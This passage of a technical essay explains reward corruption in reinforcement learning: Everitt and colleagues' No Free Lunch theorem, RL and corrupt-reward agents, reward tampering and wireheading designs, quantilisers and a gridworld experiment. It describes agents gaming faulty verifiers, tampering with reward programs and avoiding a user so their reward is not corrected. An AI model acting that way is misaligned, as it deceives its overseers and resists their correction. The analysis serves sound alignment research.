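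These were artificial faults in an easy task, but Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern with real verifiers. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase. After a model trained on this judge's rewards, 94 percent of its outputs were "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

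Egashira and colleagues also used a correct verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the models mostly kept producing the trigger, now together with correct reasoning.

The correct verifier helped because it did not share the faulty one's mistake. Repeated readings from one sensor don't provide that kind of independent check. They test whether the readings are consistent over time, which is a good way to detect noise, occasional contamination or an adversary who can corrupt only a limited amount of data. The shower sensor is wrong in the same way on every visit, so repetition does not reveal its error. To find it, the robot would need to observe the shower's reward from another position, where the short circuit does not affect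 the reading.

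## The proof that no learner succeeds without assumptions about the corruption

Q-learning treats every reward reading as correct, and robust averaging relies on the majority of readings. Both fail in the shower example. Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can succeed if it knows nothing about the corruption, even with unlimited memory and computing power. They call the result a No Free Lunch theorem, after a family of results about optimisation.

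The theorem has two conditions. The possible rewards must be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of environments, M, must include every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps t,

Reg(M, π, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, t)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. The left side is the worst-case regret of π. The maximum on the right is the loss from the unluckiest combination of policy and environment. In the flat, that combination could be a robot that stays in the shower when the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and the shower 0. It loses 100 over a hundred steps, so every policy must lose at least 50 in some flat.

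### A mirror image for every environment

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, which has the same states, actions and transitions. The true reward of each state becomes 1 minus the original, and a new corruption function undoes the change:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s)

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

In the mirror image, the agent observes C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), exactly what it observed before. The even spacing of rewards guarantees that 1 minus a possible reward is also a possible reward. For the flat, steps of 0.2 will do:

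| Room | True reward in the original | True reward in the mirror image | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot never sees the true rewards, so the two flats produce the same histories with the same probabilities, and the robot behaves the same way in both. This holds even if the policy uses random numbers.

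At each step, the true rewards in the two flats add up to 1. If a policy's expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original, it is therefore t − G in the mirror image. Leaving out the starting moment in the hall, a robot that spends a hundred steps in the kitchen collects 60 in the original and 40 in the mirror image. If it spends them in the shower instead, it collects 0 in the original and 100 in the mirror image.

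It follows that the best policy for one flat is the worst for the other. Let B be the highest total any policy can expect in the original, and W the lowest. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then t − W. The policy's two regrets are B − G in the original and (t − W) − (t − G) in the mirror image, which simplifies to G − W. Their sum is

(B − G) + (G − W) = B − W

The sum no longer depends on G, so it is the same for every policy. In the flat it is 60 − 0 = 60. The kitchen policy has regrets of 0 and 60, the shower policy has 60 and 0, and a robot that divides its time equally has 30 and 30. Because the two regrets always add up to 60, at least one of them must be 30 or more.

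In the last step, Everitt and colleagues choose the original environment to be the one in which B − W is largest. B − W is the difference between the best and the worst, so it is also the greatest regret that any policy can have in that environment. One of the two regrets is at least half of B − W, which completes the proof.

The argument does not depend on how the agent learns. The mirror image has the same transitions, so giving the robot a map of the flat would not help. More time would not help either, because the lower bound in the flat rises from 50 after a hundred steps to 500 after a thousand, whereas the regret of a good learner in an ordinary MDP grows more slowly than time. The bound is zero only when B equals W in every environment, so that the agent's choices make no difference.

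### Two states and a coin

The smallest interesting case has two states, and the agent can move to either at every step. It observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. In one world both readings are correct, and in the other both are reversed. Suppose a policy spends a fraction p of its time in the second state. Its regret per step is 1 − p in the world with correct readings and p in the world with reversed ones:

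| Policy | Readings correct | Readings reversed | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the second state (p = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second state 80 percent of the time (p = 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coin flip (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the first state (p = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The larger of p and 1 − p is always at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when p = 1/2. The cases where both true rewards are 0 or both are 1 don't change this, because every policy then has zero regret. The theorem's bound is therefore exact here. An agent that chooses a state with a single coin flip and stays there has an expected regret of 1/2 per step, although its actual regret per step will be either 0 or 1.

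Always choosing the state that looks better has the same worst case as always choosing the one that looks worse. This follows from treating correct and reversed reward readings as equally serious possibilities.

A more general rule also recommends the coin flip for these two worlds. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study learners whose feedback leaves several reward functions equally plausible. They call these functions the feasible set and propose maximising performance under the worst one. This rule is only useful if the feedback excludes some reward functions. With arbitrary corruption, the feasible set contains every reward function, including the one that is 0 everywhere, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

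### Half the worst is not the same as random

Everitt and colleagues conclude from the theorem that, without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". The theorem is weaker than that, because it does not rule out an agent with half the worst-case regret of a random agent.

For example, suppose the robot has eleven buttons, of which one leads to the kitchen and ten lead to the shower. A robot that presses buttons at random spends one step in eleven in the kitchen. If the kitchen's true reward is 1 and the shower's is 0, its regret is 10/11, or about 0.91 per step. A robot that alternates between the rooms doesn't learn from its rewards either, but its regret is never above 0.5 per step, whatever the true rewards are.

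In other cases, no agent can achieve the factor-of-two improvement that the bound allows. Suppose the robot can move freely among ten rooms. Under any policy, it spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of them, and that room could have a true reward of 1 while the others have 0. The policy's regret would then be at least 0.9 per step. A robot that picks rooms at random has a worst-case regret of exactly 0.9 per step, so no agent can do better in the worst case.

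The summary is fully correct for averages. A policy's returns in an environment and its mirror image always add up to t, so every policy, random or not, has an average return of t/2 across the two. If a policy beats a random agent by 30 in one environment, it does worse than the random agent by 30 in the other.

This average is closer to the original No Free Lunch theorems than the worst-case bound. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes them as proofs that all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. A search algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it by as much, in total, on the rest. Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, stresses that the uniform distribution is a tool for proofs and that nobody has to believe problems are actually distributed that way.

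### The objection that the result is trivial

Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", since allowing every corruption function leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward. They think it is useful because it encourages researchers to state precisely how the two are related and to study how an agent might handle the differences.

Critics have a similar complaint about the older no-free-lunch theorems. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on average over a set of equally likely problems only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. They report that the sets of problems people want to solve are unlikely to have this property.

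A class of CRMDPs that engineers care about may well lack mirror images too. The mirror image of a building in which every sensor works is one in which every sensor reads 1 minus the true reward. An engineer could reasonably rule that out, and the proof would no longer apply.

The problem is less artificial than the objection makes it look. Although the theorem assumes that every corruption function is possible, the proof uses only two environments. The difficulty remains whenever two environments look the same to the agent but require different behaviour, even if they are not mirror images. For example, in the two flats from the definition of regret, the shower sensor is broken in one and works in the other, and both cases are plausible. If the robot spends a fraction p of a hundred steps in the shower, its regret is 60p in the first flat and 40(1 − p) in the second. The worst-case regret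 is lowest at p = 0.4, where it is 24 in both flats. This is less than the 30 of the mirror-image pair, but it still grows in proportion to time.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same dilemma with a robot that can stand in the shower or bake cakes. Whichever it chooses, the reward for that activity may be corrupt and the reward for the other may be correct.

The same thing happens when a learner copies an expert instead of collecting rewards. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example with a single state, where the learner sees the expert choose action A 60 percent of the time and action B 40 percent. The expert may always choose A, with corruption replacing the choice with B 40 percent of the time, or it may choose A two times in three, with corruption replacing the choice with B 10 percent of the time. Both explanations predict the same data. If A is much better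 than B, the learner cannot be sure of performing well without a further assumption about the corruption or the feedback.

One obvious assumption to try is that simpler explanations of the data should be preferred, which is how researchers often escape No Free Lunch theorems. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), tested this idea on a problem closely related to reward corruption, in which a machine tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The machine sees only the behaviour, p(R).

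They construct a mirror image here as well. Define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Someone who scrubs the kitchen every morning may want it clean and be good at getting what they want, or may want it dirty and be consistently, perfectly bad at getting what they want. The second explanation is absurd, but it is hardly more complicated than the first, because adding two minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite.

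Choosing the simplest explanation can also lead to a useless answer. One of the simplest explanations is that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This fits any behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that such explanations are among the simplest available, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human wants and biases is more complicated. They conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot learn from observation alone.

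Preferring the simpler explanation would not help the robot in the flat either. "Every sensor works" is a shorter description than "every sensor works except the one in the shower", and both fit the readings. A robot that preferred the shorter description would therefore trust the sensor in the shower and go and stand there.

Wolpert gives an example of how easily people overlook such an assumption. In cross-validation, a scientist tests several learning methods on held-back data and keeps the one that does best, whereas in "anti-cross-validation" the scientist keeps the one that does worst. The two procedures do equally well on new cases when averaged uniformly over all problems. No scientist would choose the second, but according to Wolpert nobody has written down the assumption that justifies the first. Most people would likewise prefer a robot that seeks high readings to one that seeks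 low ones, because they assume that sensors are right more often than they are reversed. That assumption seems safe, but it is too vague to help in the shower, where the robot needs to know about one particular sensor.

The objection is right about the theorem as stated, which covers sensors nobody would build. But even much milder uncertainty still leaves the robot with a loss at every step. Everitt and colleagues go on to limit how many states can be corrupt, and the next section shows that this limit helps two natural kinds of agent very little.

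### Readings that agree and are all wrong

With decoupled feedback, the robot could check the shower's reward from the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues point out that their impossibility result still holds, because without further assumptions the agent cannot distinguish a world in which no state is corrupt from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

If the agent in the two-state example observes both rewards from each state, it reads 0 for the first state and 1 for the second both times. These readings agree, but they would also agree if observations from both states reversed every reward, in which case the first state would be the better one. The mirror-image world keeps all the readings and replaces each true reward with 1 minus itself. The agent again behaves identically in both worlds, its returns again add up to t, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

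Real faults can be consistent in this way. For example, a second copy of the boat game's scoring program would give the same wrong score as the first. A second reading is therefore useful only if the designers have some reason to believe that whatever corrupted the first did not also corrupt the second.

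## Why treating reward as evidence also fails

Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can do about as badly as possible even if it knows that most of its sensors work and uses reward only as evidence about the true reward. We might expect that knowledge to help a lot, because the No Free Lunch proof allows sensors that nobody would build. We might expect treating reward as evidence to help further, because a robot that did so would have no reason to stand in the shower once it suspected the sensor there.

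### Assumptions that should help

The first step is to limit the corruption. Some states may be safe, meaning the observed reward there is always the true reward. A safe state might be the laboratory where engineers have checked the robot's sensors. The other states are risky, and at most q of them are corrupt. The agent knows q and which states are safe, but not which risky states are corrupt.

This limits the number of wrong readings but not the size of their errors. Everitt and colleagues also considered the assumption that every reading is within a small distance of the true reward. They point out that all their examples violate this assumption. In the shower example, the reading is 1 when the true reward is 0.

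They then assume that the environment is easy in three ways. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never get trapped. In every state, it has an action that keeps it there. High true rewards are also common among the risky states. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of these states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

The last condition is easier to use if we rank the n risky states by true reward. The lowest reward must be at least 1/n, the next at least 2/n, and so on up to the highest, which must be 1. The robot's flat fails this test because the hall and the shower have a true reward of 0.

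The condition excludes hopeless searches, in which every state is worth 0 except one good state that also reads 0 because its sensor is broken. It doesn't apply to the safe states, because if those had high rewards too, the agent could stay in one of them.

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent can stay in one place and keep collecting reward, which they concede is rarely possible outside toy problems. This assumption strengthens their negative result, because it makes the task easier and the agent still fails.

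### Two agents with the same readings

The theorem is about two idealised agents. Each starts with a prior b, which gives every CRMDP in the class some probability above zero, and each updates these probabilities correctly as it observes states and rewards. They differ only in what they maximise:

RL agent: Σ b(μ) Ĝ(μ, π, t)

CR agent: Σ b(μ) Ġ(μ, π, t)

The sums run over all environments μ in the class. Ġ is the expected total true reward from the definition of regret, and Ĝ is the same total for observed reward. "CR" stands for corrupt reward.

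Few real programs could carry out these calculations, but some approximate them. Q-learning converges to the RL agent's policy in simple settings. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward from a supervisor's actions. Everitt and colleagues regard this as an attempt to build a CR agent.

The flat shows why the CR agent looks promising. Suppose the robot trusts the kitchen's reading of 0.6 but gives probability p to the shower sensor being broken, in which case the true reward there is 0 instead of the observed 1. The expected true reward in the shower is then 1 − p, so a CR agent prefers the kitchen whenever p is above 0.4. An RL agent goes to the shower whatever p is, because it expects to observe a reward of 1 there even if it is certain that the sensor is broken.

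### Six rooms and two broken sensors

Theorem 16 in the 2017 paper states that for any number n of risky states, with n ≥ q > 1, there is a class of environments that satisfies all these assumptions and in which both agents have a worst-case regret of

1 − 1/n

per step in the long run. No agent could do worse under these assumptions, because every risky state is worth at least 1/n.

Take a flat with six risky rooms, where the robot can move from any room to any other in one step. At most two of the sensors are broken. The robot visits all the rooms and gets the readings in the second column:

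| Room | Observed reward | True reward if every sensor works | True reward if sensors 1 and 6 are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

An RL agent settles in room 6. If sensors 1 and 6 are broken, it collects 1/6 per step when it could have collected 1 in room 1, so it loses 5/6 per step forever.

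A CR agent's choice depends on its prior. Suppose the table shows the only two possibilities, and the agent gives the last column probability p. Room 6 is then worth 1 − 5p/6 on average, and room 5 is worth 5/6 in either case. The agent chooses room 6 if p is below 1/5 and room 1 if p is above 4/5. In between, it chooses room 5, a sensible compromise that loses only 1/6 per step.

But the assumptions also allow the broken sensors to be in rooms 1 and 5, with room 5 truly worth 1/6 and room 1 truly worth 1. The same construction works against rooms 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the agent settles in room 1, it does badly even when every sensor works, because room 1 is then worth 1/6. So for any room the agent might favour, there is a flat with exactly these readings where that room is worth 1/6 and another room is worth 1. The agent cannot tell that it is in that flat, so it goes to its favourite room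 and loses 5/6 per step.

Safe rooms would not help, because in the proof they all have the lowest possible reward. The robot can be certain of their rewards and still have no reason to stay there.

The worst-case regret rises with the number of rooms. In a flat with a hundred risky rooms, it is 0.99 per step even if only two sensors, 2 percent of the total, are broken.

This construction needs two broken sensors because of the assumption that high rewards are common. If only sensor 6 were broken and room 6 were worth 1/6, the true rewards in order would be 1/6, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. The assumption requires the second lowest to be at least 2/6 and the highest to be 1, so this flat violates it. For room 6 to be worth only 1/6, another room must be worth more than its sensor reads, so a second sensor must be broken. If at most one sensor could be broken, the robot could therefore be sure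 from these readings that room 6 was worth 1.

With other readings, a single broken sensor can cause the same loss. Suppose all six sensors read 1 and the robot knows that at most one is broken. At least five rooms are worth 1, but the sixth may be worth only 1/6. A CR agent will stay in the room whose sensor it considers most reliable. If that sensor is the broken one, the agent loses 5/6 per step.

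For the CR agent, the theorem also requires that, in at least one environment, the prior leaves the agent with a single favourite state after it has visited them all. Everitt and colleagues note that almost every prior meets this condition, though some very uniform ones may not.

### Wrong goal, missing information

The two agents lose the same amount for different reasons. The RL agent has the wrong goal, so better information about the sensors would only help it find the highest reading sooner.

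Everitt and colleagues also show this failure in a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, another had a true reward of 0.9, and most of the rest were worth 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning observed an average reward of 0.92 but collected a true reward of 0.009. With four of the 0.9 tiles instead of one, its true reward was still 0.009. They did not test a CR agent.

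The CR agent has the right goal but lacks the data to pursue it. Bayes' rule shows where its learning stops. For the shower sensor, the odds after any number of readings are

P(broken | readings) / P(works | readings) = [P(readings | broken) / P(readings | works)] × P(broken) / P(works)

Both explanations predict a reading of 1 on every visit, so the fraction in square brackets is 1, and the odds after a thousand visits are the same as before the first. The agent can rule out every environment that would have produced different readings, but its readings can't change the relative odds of the environments that remain.

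Correcting the agent's goal does not solve both problems. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an agent that learns a utility function (how much each state is really worth) from its rewards. In the simplest version, the agent assumes that every observed reward is the state's true value. They prove that this agent values every action exactly as an RL agent does.

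Their example is a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to its being worth +1, so losing is worth −1/3 on average. A neutral position is worth 0. But the program can also lose and set its sensor to report 1. It predicts that this reading would raise its probability that losing is worth +1 to certainty, so it values the plan at 1 and prefers it to reaching the neutral position.

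To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter added a constraint. The agent may take an action only if it predicts each reward with the probability that its beliefs about utility imply. For the chess program, the probability of seeing a 1 after a loss should be 1/3. Tampering would make a 1 certain, so the constraint forbids it. The program then again values a loss at −1/3 and tries to avoid it.

This removes the motive for wireheading, but it assumes that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could also corrupt its reward inadvertently, though they think this unlikely in most realistic cases. The shower is one exception, because the robot corrupts its reward just by walking in. An agent that treats every reward it hasn't tampered with as accurate will accept the reward of 1 it receives there.

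In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter explain that a Bayesian agent cannot expect a plan to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, because if it could foresee the shift, it would already have made it. An agent that learns the true reward function by Bayesian updating therefore gains nothing by planning to feed itself false data. They add that the agent may still prefer situations that corrupted data make look good, citing Theorem 16 as a reason.

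*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studied several such designs. In its running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the program that computes the reward initially gives reward for rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program directly by stepping on certain other squares. A standard RL agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

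One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by its current reward program, so that changing the program can't make a plan look better. But if the agent considers how a new program would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to keep the old one. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though the program will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user. It then collects diamonds because the user corrects the program, supplying the information that the original lacked.

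A second design, direct learning, is closer to the CR agent. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats data from the user as evidence of what that reward is. Under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. This is mostly desirable, although Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

Direct learning still needs a prior over intended reward functions and a likelihood, which specifies how probable each piece of data would be under each function. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from its data, and the designer has to supply it. In the grid, the agent goes to the user because it already knows that the user is trustworthy. In the flat, the designer would have to specify how often a shower sensor reads 1 when the true reward is 0, which the robot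 can't find out itself.

Another design in the 2021 paper bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. This can help when an agent has put a picture in front of its camera, because it may remember what was there before. But beliefs only summarise past actions and observations, so they can't contain information that was missing from both, such as an accurate reading in the shower, which the robot has never had.

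The designs stop tampering from being a useful way to get reward, as Everitt and colleagues intended. The researchers state that specifying a good reward function remains an open problem.

### How much a good prior helps

Theorem 16 concerns the worst case in a class of environments that Everitt and colleagues built for the proof. The robot would do much better in most flats with the same six readings.

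If true rewards must be whole sixths, 171 different sets of true rewards fit the readings and satisfy the assumptions with at most two broken sensors. Room 6 is worth 1 in 156 of them and 1/6 in only one. Suppose a CR agent considers all 171 equally likely. It will stay in room 6, where its average regret is very small. The table compares it with a robot that ignores its readings, picks a room at random and stays there:

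| Policy | Average regret per step over the 171 cases | Worst-case regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| CR agent, which stays in room 6 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Room picked at random | 0.33 | 0.42 |

On average, the CR agent is far better. It is worse only for someone who cares mainly about the worst case, where picking at random halves the loss. (Quantilising agents, which pick at random among states with high readings, try to get some of both advantages.)

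The CR agent maximises expected true reward by definition, so no other agent has lower expected regret under the same prior. If the prior is right about how often and where sensors fail, no other agent does better on average.

For example, suppose a company has robots in 1,000 flats where the kitchen correctly reads 0.6 and the shower reads 1. In 700 flats the shower sensor is broken and the shower is worth 0, while in the other 300 the shower is worth 1. A CR agent that assigns probability 0.7 to the sensor being broken stays in the kitchen. It loses 0.4 per step in 300 flats and nothing in the rest, an average loss of 0.12 per step across all the flats. An RL agent goes to the shower and loses 0.6 per step in 700 flats, an average of 0.42.

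Everitt and colleagues would reply that corruption is not spread at random. In their examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent tries to reach, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. They compare the problem to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow on certain inputs. Its average speed is little help to someone who regularly has to sort those inputs.

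This is a good reason not to assume that every set of true rewards is equally likely, but it is a weaker argument against CR agents in general. An agent that always seeks the highest reading will tend to find sensors that read too high, but a good prior can account for this, as it does in the case of the company's flats. The examples are also a biased sample, because a sensor that reads too low rarely produces behaviour strange enough to write about.

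The greater difficulty is that the prior has to be correct from the start. Suppose the company had given its robots a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.7 that the shower sensor was broken. The CR agent would expect a true reward of 0.9 in the shower, go there, and lose as much as the RL agent, and after a million steps its probability would still be 0.1.

Bayesian learners usually recover from a bad prior. A robot that is 90 percent sure the left-hand door leads to the kitchen will find out whether it is right the first time it goes through. But nothing the robot observes tests its belief about the shower sensor in this way.

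Statisticians call a quantity like this non-identifiable. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), once the part of a model that the data can identify is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about the rest. *Bayesian sensitivity analysis for a missing data model* (2023) describes the same effect for an unknown that governs how missing data relate to observed data. Uncertainty about this unknown remains even with unlimited observations, and with one way of setting up the prior, the data don't change beliefs about it at all.

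The data do change that belief under a prior that links the unknown to something that can be learned from the data. The robot's designers could supply such a link between the kitchen and the shower, but the robot could not check from its own readings whether the link was correct.

The company's figure of 700 broken sensors must also have come from outside the robots' experience, from someone who inspected the sensors or measured the true value of the showers in some other way. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers knew exactly how observed reward depended on true reward, they could define an uncorrupted reward function and would not have the problem. A CR agent is therefore most useful when its designers know well how sensors fail in general but do not know which ones have failed.

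When there is no trustworthy prior, Lazzati and Metelli propose measuring how much the best available choice could lose under the worst reward function that still fits the feedback. They call this the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. For the six rooms, it is 5/6 per step if the robot must settle in one of them. If the uninformativeness is too high, they suggest either collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

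## What can be done when only the current state's reward is seen

A robot that sees a room's reward only while it is in that room cannot find out which of its sensors are broken. It may still do well if its designers can tell it something true about how faults occur. Researchers have found three assumptions that help: corrupt states are few and good ones many, true rewards change gradually from one state to the next, or the observed reward rises and falls with the true one as long as the robot behaves in familiar ways. Each supports a guarantee, but the robot cannot tell from its own readings whether any of the assumptions holds.

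### Picking at random from the good-looking states

In the six-room flat, the RL agent and the CR agent each settled in one favourite room, and under the assumptions that room could always be the worst one. Everitt and colleagues respond with a quantilising agent, which has no favourite. They take the idea from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks, with equal probability, one of the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

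Suppose there are n states, with no safe ones among them, and at most q are corrupt. Let m be the number of states on the list. At most q of these are corrupt, and at worst their true reward is 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ (1 − q/m)

The assumption that high rewards are common means that at most δn states are worth less than δ, so m is at least (1 − δ)n. (The assumption concerns true rewards, whereas the list uses observed ones. A good state that reads too low will be missing from the list, but it also uses up one of the q faults, and the result below still holds.) If we write x for 1 − δ, the expression becomes

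(1 − x)(1 − q/(xn)) = 1 + q/n − x − q/(xn)

Lowering the threshold makes x larger. The agent then accepts worse states, but the corrupt ones make up a smaller part of the list. The best compromise is x = √(q/n), where the two losses are equal. No policy can collect more than 1 per step, so with this threshold the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms and one broken sensor, so 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt. The threshold is 0.968, and at least 32 rooms pass it. The robot loses up to 3 percent by accepting a slightly imperfect room and another 3 percent through the risk of picking the room with the broken sensor. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06, while the RL and CR agents can have regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

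The quantiliser's regret bound rises quickly with the share of corrupt states, from 0.19 at 1 percent to 0.36 at 4 percent and 0.75 at 25 percent. For the six rooms with two broken sensors, the bound is 0.82, hardly better than the CR agent's 0.83. The threshold there is 0.42, so the quantiliser picks one of rooms 3 to 6, and its actual worst-case regret is only 0.46. If every sensor works, it loses 0.25 per step. A robot that ignores its readings and picks any of the six rooms loses 0.42 in both cases, so the quantiliser does slightly worse in the worst case but better when all the sensors work.

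Randomising helps only because the corrupt states may be the ones the agent seeks out. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would achieve nothing if corrupt states occurred at random. They also appeal to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On a mild reading of the law, reward can remain a good measure as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard.

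Reinforcement learning programs already use randomness to explore, but the usual kinds do not have this effect. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. A softmax agent may take any action, but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values. Both randomise over actions, and many actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

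The robot has eleven buttons, one for the kitchen and ten for the shower. In this example, the kitchen has a true reward of 0.9, while the shower has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy robot reaches the kitchen only when a random press hits its button, which happens on 0.9 percent of steps. A softmax robot rates each of the ten shower buttons above the kitchen button, so it goes to the kitchen at most one time in eleven, however random its choices are. The quantiliser lists the two states and picks each with probability one half, so its average true reward is 0.45.

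This simple agent needs a world where it can stay in one place and keep collecting reward. Everitt and colleagues also define a general version for worlds where it must move around. Because hundreds of high-reward policies might get their reward from the same corrupt state, as a boat can circle one lagoon in many ways, the general agent looks for policies that get their reward from separate groups of states. A group counts if each of its k states contributes at least δ/k to the policy's average observed reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the groups combined and follows the policy whose group contains that state. The bound is again 1 − δ(1 − q/m), where m is now the total number of states in the groups.

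The drawback is a much lower δ. If a robot spends nine tenths of its time travelling between rewards, δ cannot exceed 0.1, and the bound is at least 0.9. Everitt and colleagues offer the general version for theoretical purposes only, because it must estimate the value of every policy. They speculate that a quantiliser in the boat race could give up about 20 percent of its points and then choose among many policies that win.

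All this depends on corrupt states being rare, which depends on how the designers divide the world into states. A faulty shower is one corrupt state if each room is a state, but thirty if each floor tile is. Wireheading is harder to handle because, when the robot can cut its sensor wire, every room has a second version with the wire cut. Half of all states may then be corrupt, which raises the bound to 0.91. If the rooms with a cut wire all read 1 and the highest accurate reading is 0.6, any threshold above 0.6 leaves only rooms with a cut wire on the list. Everitt and colleagues suggest that wireheading policies may be comparatively rare because they need deliberate sequences of actions. Even if so, one such sequence can corrupt every state that follows.

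The robot also cannot tell how many of its states are corrupt. If forty rooms gave readings above the threshold, the readings would be the same whether one or all of them were false.

### The gridworld of 2017

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantiliser on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning got stuck on the one corrupt tile. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it got 0 for walking into a wall. Reaching a goal did not end the task. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps, with ε = 0.1 for Q-learning and three thresholds for the quantiliser. The highest threshold, 0.8, is the recommended value from the theory for one corrupt tile in 25.

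Each cell gives the average observed reward, followed by the average true reward:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.0085 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.0092 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
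| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

Q-learning leaves the corrupt tile only when it explores. The quantiliser observes about as much reward as Q-learning, but its true reward is far higher. The averages don't show how much its results vary between runs. In each run it settles on one tile for good, so with four goals, about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile and earn almost no true reward.

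The grid violates the assumption that high rewards are common. The assumption requires that at most half the tiles be worth less than 1/2, but 24 of the 25 tiles fall below that value when there is one goal tile, and 21 do when there are four. If the assumption held, the bound would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64. With four goal tiles, the quantiliser still exceeded 0.64 because four of the five tiles on its list were good. With one goal tile, the list has only two tiles, so the quantiliser cannot reach 0.64.

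The results for one goal tile are odd in another way. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each puts the goals and the corrupt tile on the list. An agent that followed the definition would therefore average about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four, whatever the threshold. The figures for two and four goals roughly match this. With one goal, 0.133 and 0.049 are much too low for chance to explain over 100 runs, so the programmed agent probably departed from the definition somewhere. Everitt and colleagues say only that the best threshold varied with the number of goals. The experiment supports the general idea, but it is poor evidence about how to choose δ.

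### Smooth rewards and spiky faults

Unlike the quantiliser, Mancuso and colleagues' method is designed to identify corrupt states. It assumes that similar states have similar true rewards. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards of x and y can differ by at most that distance (a Lipschitz condition). If two observed rewards differ by more than the distance between their states, at least one of them must be false.

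To identify which reward is false, Mancuso and colleagues assume that corruption is "spiky". They give each state a violation score, which can be the number of other states with which it breaks the condition. The assumption requires at least one state to be uncorrupted. It also requires every corrupt state's score, computed against only the uncorrupted states, to be higher than any uncorrupted state's score computed against all states.

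The detection algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort all states by violation score, highest first, and start with an empty set of corrupt states.
2. Take the next state and recalculate its score, leaving out the states already in the set.
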